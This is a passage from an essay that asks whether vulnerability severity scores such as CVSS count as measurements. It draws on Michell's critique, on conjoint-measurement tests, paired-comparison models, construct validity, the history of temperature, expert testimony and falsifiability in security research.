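Anyone can check FIRST's forecast by counting CVE entries, but there is no such count for severity. Mell compares the problem with one in electronics. An engineer can find out which of two unlabelled resistors has more resistance by measuring their effect on voltage, but no instrument can show which of two vulnerabilities is more severe. Mell therefore treats expert opinion as the ground truth.

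Experts can rank vulnerabilities by severity, but it's less clear that severity is a quantity, as electrical resistance is. CVSS's critics at CERT/CC doubt that it is, while the CVSS SIG assumes it is by giving scores to a decimal place. Hubbard and Seiersen avoid the question by asking about money, and EPSS's developers avoid it by counting attacks.

### Michell's objection

Stevens, who devised the rules about scales, defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. CVSS has a rule, so it measures severity by that definition. The psychologist Joel Michell objected in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) that the definition leaves out what makes a measurement informative.

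The difference between any two different lengths is itself a length, so one length can be 2.5 times another. To measure a length is to find its ratio to a unit. People can rank many things, such as pains or insults, that may not have this structure. Michell treats the claim that an attribute is a quantity as a hypothesis that may be false, and he thinks scientists should test it before they build an instrument.

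Michell found 44 psychology books that defined measurement. Of these, 39 used some version of Stevens's definition, and none used anything like the one physicists use. Michell thinks Stevens's definition allowed psychologists to skip testing whether an attribute is a quantity. The SIG also skipped this test when it built an instrument, both in fitting an equation to severity bands and in spreading a ranking over a 0 to 10 scale.

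The objection allows for indirect evidence, so nobody has to combine vulnerabilities the way rods are laid end to end to add their lengths. Michell accepts that temperature is a quantity, although the evidence for it is entirely indirect. But there has to be some test that could show severity is not a quantity.

### A test on nine flaws

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory that provides such a test, called conjoint measurement. It needs only rankings. Suppose two experts each rank nine flaws, one for every combination of three levels of exploitability and three levels of impact, with 1 as the least severe:

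| Exploitability | Expert A: low impact | A: medium | A: high | Expert B: low impact | B: medium | B: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The test is whether a ranking could come from adding points for exploitability to points for impact. One condition, called independence or single cancellation, is that raising either factor always makes a flaw more severe, whatever the level of the other. Both experts' rankings meet this condition, because the ranks rise along every row and down every column.

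Double cancellation is harder to satisfy:

1. Both experts rank medium exploitability with low impact (3) above low exploitability with medium impact (2). The step from low to medium must therefore add more points for exploitability than for impact.
2. Both rank high exploitability with medium impact (8) above medium exploitability with high impact (7). The step from medium to high must also add more points for exploitability.
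3. The whole rise from low to high must then add more points for exploitability. High exploitability with low impact therefore has to rank above low exploitability with high impact.

Expert A ranks them that way, 6 against 5, and expert B does the opposite. A's ranking fits a scale that adds 0, 4 or 10 points for exploitability to 0, 2 or 7 for impact, but no set of points can be added to give B's ranking. Multiplying the two factors wouldn't help, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. B's view may still be sensible, for instance that a catastrophe matters more when everything else about the flaw is mild. Severity might still be a quantity for B if the factors combine in some more complicated way.

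The test requires rankings that experts made without the CVSS formula. CVSS scores can't be used as evidence because the formula can guarantee the result. Version 3.1 adds Impact to Exploitability, so its unrounded scores for flaws with unchanged scope pass automatically.

Passing the test on nine flaws is weak evidence. There are 42 ways to rank them that satisfy independence, and only six violate double cancellation, so an expert who picked one at random would pass six times out of seven. In 20 of the 42, the comparisons in steps 1 and 2 favour different factors, so nothing follows about step 3. Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, call such cases untestable, while *Some problems in testing the double cancellation condition in conjoint measurement* (1988) argues that they count in favour of adding. A five-by-five grid is a much tougher test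 because it contains 100 three-by-three grids, but even a ranking that passes on all of them may not fit a sum.

A single failure is also weak evidence, because experts A and B differ only in the order of two neighbouring flaws, and the people who ranked vectors for Mell changed their rankings far more than that between attempts. The same failure would have to recur across many experts and sessions to be good evidence. Nobody appears to have published such a test for severity, although the comparisons that the SIG and NIST collected might be enough to begin one.

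### What votes can measure

The psychologist Louis Thurstone found a use for such inconsistency in 1927. If a person's impression of each thing varies from one moment to the next, they will reverse their ranking of two things more often when the two seem closer together. The frequency of reversals therefore shows how far apart the two things seem.

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of this kind. Each item has a strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of A's and B's strengths. The Elo formula behind CVSS 4.0 is the same model on a different scale.

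The model can fail to fit the experts' judgements. If experts call flaw A worse than B by 3 to 1, and B worse than C by 2 to 1, then under the model they should call A worse than C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, the model doesn't describe these experts. FIRST doesn't appear to have reported this kind of check for version 4.0.

If the model does fit, it gives an interval scale of how strongly experts tend to judge one flaw worse than another. Distance on this scale depends on how easily people can tell two things apart, not on how much they differ in harm. If a panel compares repair bills of $100,000 and $101,000, nearly everyone will pick the second as larger, so the model will place the bills far apart. The same panel might split evenly over two flaws whose real costs differ by $1 million, and the model would then place those flaws close together.

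Whether a model fits the data also depends on the test used. Perline and colleagues tried the Rasch model, a close relative of Bradley and Terry's, on nine yes-or-no facts that the US parole board used to assess prisoners, such as whether they had finished school. Data on 490 people fitted the model well overall, and eight of the nine facts passed individually. But six of the nine failed when the researchers tested whether each fact kept the same place on the scale among people with low and high total scores.

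Psychologists still disagree about what a good fit would prove. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell in 2004 that these models do test whether an attribute is a quantity, but only together with other assumptions, as with most scientific hypotheses. Michell maintained in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science* (2008) that nobody had yet seriously tested the hypothesis that such attributes are quantities. The dispute is premature for severity because the SIG's data are not public.

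### Severity by definition

Operationalism would make the test unnecessary. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it. On this view, length is what rulers and similar procedures give, and severity is what the CVSS procedure gives. Stevens took a similar attitude when he remarked that "Measurement is the business of pinning numbers on things" (quoted in Michell, 2009, *A definition made to measure*).

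This has advantages for a public standard. A contract that requires a supplier to fix every flaw scored 9.0 or above needs a definite scoring procedure, but the parties don't have to agree on what severity is.

But if the procedure defines severity, no version of CVSS can be more accurate than another. Where versions 3.1 and 4.0 score the same flaw differently, an operationalist has to say they measure two quantities with the same name. The SIG could then defend version 4.0 only as more useful, not as a better measure of severity.

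A definition also can't be used on its own to predict what will happen. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research makes this point about passwords in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). If an organisation defines a secure password as one with more than six characters, it can prove that longer passwords are more secure, but it can't conclude from that definition that people who use them suffer fewer break-ins. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble.

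### Severity as a construct

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, the same Meehl who compared clinicians with formulas, set out a stricter standard for scores, which they called construct validity. Many psychological attributes have no agreed outcome to check a test against, so Cronbach and Meehl proposed writing down how the attribute should relate to other things, then checking whether the test scores show those relationships.

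Severity could have such a network of predictions. Flaws with higher scores should cost victims more and take longer to clean up after when attacks succeed. Criminals should pay more for ways to exploit them. Two methods of scoring severity should agree more closely with each other than either does with something like how well known the software is. If several of these predictions held, the score would deserve some trust even without a true value to compare it with. But that would not show that going from 7 to 8 is the same increase in severity as going from 8 to 9.

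Borsboom later argued for a stricter condition, that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Some CVSS metrics come close to meeting this condition. For example, whether an attack needs a password is a fact about the software, and an analyst who tries the attack will answer accordingly. It is harder to name one property that causes the overall score, because a flaw that exposes patient records and one that stops a factory are bad in different ways.

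The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises a similar objection to measures of overall health, because he thinks health has several dimensions and no single amount. If severity is like that, the separate damage ratings may be informative, but any total reflects a choice about which kinds of damage matter more.

### The example of temperature

Defenders of uncertain measurements often say that temperature once had the same problem. Early instruments showed only that one thing was hotter than another. When makers added scales, mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but differed in between. Nobody could check which was right without already having a correct thermometer.

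Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how physicists resolved this problem. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, without assuming which fluid measured temperature correctly. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed well under varied conditions. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature, and physicists worked out how far real instruments departed from that ideal, improving the theory and the instruments together.

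Eran Tal and other philosophers conclude from such cases that a reading becomes a measurement when people have a model of how the instrument works, can correct for its errors, and find that different instruments then agree within the expected uncertainty. On this account, no single test has to prove in advance that an attribute is a quantity.

Michell replies that the success of temperature doesn't show that every attribute with degrees is a quantity. In later work he argues that some attributes have ordered degrees, but the differences between those degrees can't be compared. The philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, illustrates this with depression. One patient may be more depressed than a second because of suicidal thoughts, and the second more depressed than a third because of anxiety. If those differences are of different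 kinds, there is no fact about which is larger.

This is a stronger claim than the usual complaint that nobody knows how far apart two CVSS scores should be, which implies that a correct distance exists. If severity is like depression as Michell describes it, there is no such distance for a better formula to find.

Larroulet Philippi concludes that Michell's argument doesn't refute the optimists, because they need not describe the attribute as Michell does, but that they still have much to prove. That seems right for severity too. CVSS has not yet passed even Regnault's modest test. Wunder's participants often changed their own ratings, and version 4.0 reversed some of version 3.1's rankings without a theory to explain which version was wrong.

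### Taking an expert's word

Even if severity is not a quantity, a reader can learn about a flaw from an expert's report, just as people learn most of what they know from others. Thomas Reid thought listeners could trust what they are told unless they have a reason not to, while David Hume thought they needed evidence that such reports tend to be true. The two views differ little in practice for expert claims, because there is usually some reason for doubt and some evidence to weigh against it.

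In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed the evidence a non-expert has for judging experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their track record. The last two matter most in security. A vendor has an interest in giving its own product a low score, while an analyst who has reproduced hundreds of attacks has a track record.

Because of that record, a reader can take the analyst's word and know that a stranger can run commands on the file-sharing server without a password. The record doesn't justify the same trust in the 9.8, because the score adds the SIG's opinion about how such facts combine, and nobody has a record of being right about that.

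### When experts disagree

David Christensen gave philosophers their standard example of disagreement in 2007. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill evenly, and each works out the share. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. Others, such as Thomas Kelly, reply that a person who has actually reasoned correctly may keep somewhat more confidence than the one who hasn't. A company that sees only two published scores can't use that reply, because it can't tell which scorer reasoned correctly.

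How much the disagreement matters depends on what it is about:

- If two analysts disagree about whether an attack needs a password, one of them is wrong about the software, and a test can settle it. Until then, neither report gives the reader knowledge.
- When Wunder's participants split over whether the malicious PDF attack was local, they may have agreed on every fact about the attack. They disagreed about FIRST's rules, and FIRST can answer that.
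- If one expert ranks a data leak above a stopped service and another does the reverse, they may simply value different things. Averaging their answers gives a compromise, which may be useful but is not an estimate of anything.

The last kind of disagreement may be common. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed widely over which advice to ordinary users was most important.

Agreement among experts can also mislead if they all learned the answer from the same table. This is the problem with asking the SIG's own members to confirm its equation.

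### The probability of one attack

Neither an attack nor the absence of one would show that a forecaster was right to give the file-sharing flaw a 22% chance of attack this month, though such a forecast seems to avoid these problems. The mathematician Richard von Mises concluded that probability has meaning only for a long series of similar events. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti instead treated it as a person's degree of belief, which makes sense for a single event but may be badly mistaken.

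A forecaster's record connects the two ideas, but two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and still give the same flaw different probabilities. Suppose attackers use 40 of 1,000 flaws. One forecaster gives every flaw a 4% chance. Another gives 100 flaws a 22% chance and the other 900 a 2% chance, and attackers use 22 of the first group and 18 of the second. Both forecasters' percentages match the share of flaws that attackers used, but they differ on each flaw in the smaller group, which the first forecaster puts at 4% and the second at 22%.

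The second forecast is better because it separates the flaws more finely without losing accuracy. A third forecaster might split the group of 100 again and give the file-sharing flaw 60%, so a good record can't show that 22% is the one true probability of this attack. But it can give a team enough reason to use 22% when deciding what to patch, if nobody has a more informative forecast that is equally well tested and the flaw resembles those in the record.

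### Claims that nobody can refute

The time limit in such forecasts matters because it allows them to be proved wrong. Herley points out that a break-in proves a system insecure, but no number of years without one proves it secure. The claim that a system is insecure without some protection can therefore never be proved wrong, because an attack may still come. Security advice then accumulates, since new threats can add rules that no evidence can remove. Someone who followed the standard advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise as much random information as the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

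Severity scores are much easier to raise than to lower. A researcher can get a low score raised by demonstrating a complete takeover of a server, but ten researchers' failed attempts may not get a high score lowered, because someone more skilled might still succeed. NVD analysts also push scores up when they assume the worst about a vaguely described vulnerability.

Herley's remedy is to state in advance what observation would count against a claim. EPSS does this by specifying a date and what counts as an attack. A company could test its policy in the same way by predicting that organisations that fix every flaw scored 9.0 or above within a week will suffer fewer break-ins over the next year than similar ones that don't. A negative result might still not be decisive, because the harm may be too rare to show up. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until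 a ship sinks, and if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a study would have to follow millions of users for several years.

Herley's idea that a scientific claim must risk refutation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. A year later Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, used it to criticise security research in general, while conceding that it can be hard to agree on what counts as a refutation. Jonathan Spring, the CVSS critic, answered that paper with Moore and Pym in *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017). They argue that philosophers have moved on from Popper, and that few sciences consist of universal laws that one observation could overturn. Meteorologists and palaeontologists also study events they can't reproduce, such as hurricanes and extinctions.

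They recommend explaining how things work and checking the explanation in several ways, including case studies, repeated measurements and experiments where possible. In one line of research they describe, a meter that rates password strength led people to choose better passwords in a laboratory, but it made no visible difference in real use on an account of little value. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest when a meter helps.

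This fairly corrects the view that a claim is worthless unless a single observation could refute it. Herley's practical point still holds, because a severity score that no mixture of evidence could lower would be just as uninformative under the broader standard. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) returns to Popper's approach and proposes using counterexamples to improve claims of security.

CERT/CC cites Spring, Moore and Pym's paper as the inspiration for the design of SSVC. According to the SSVC documentation, numbers become more useful when data are available and the people involved agree on how to measure, and vulnerability management meets neither condition. That is now too pessimistic for recorded attacks, since EPSS has daily data and a working definition, however imperfect, but it still looks right for severity. More data about flaws won't settle what their scores should be until people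 agree on whether a day without a hospital's computers is worse than the loss of its patients' records, and by how much.
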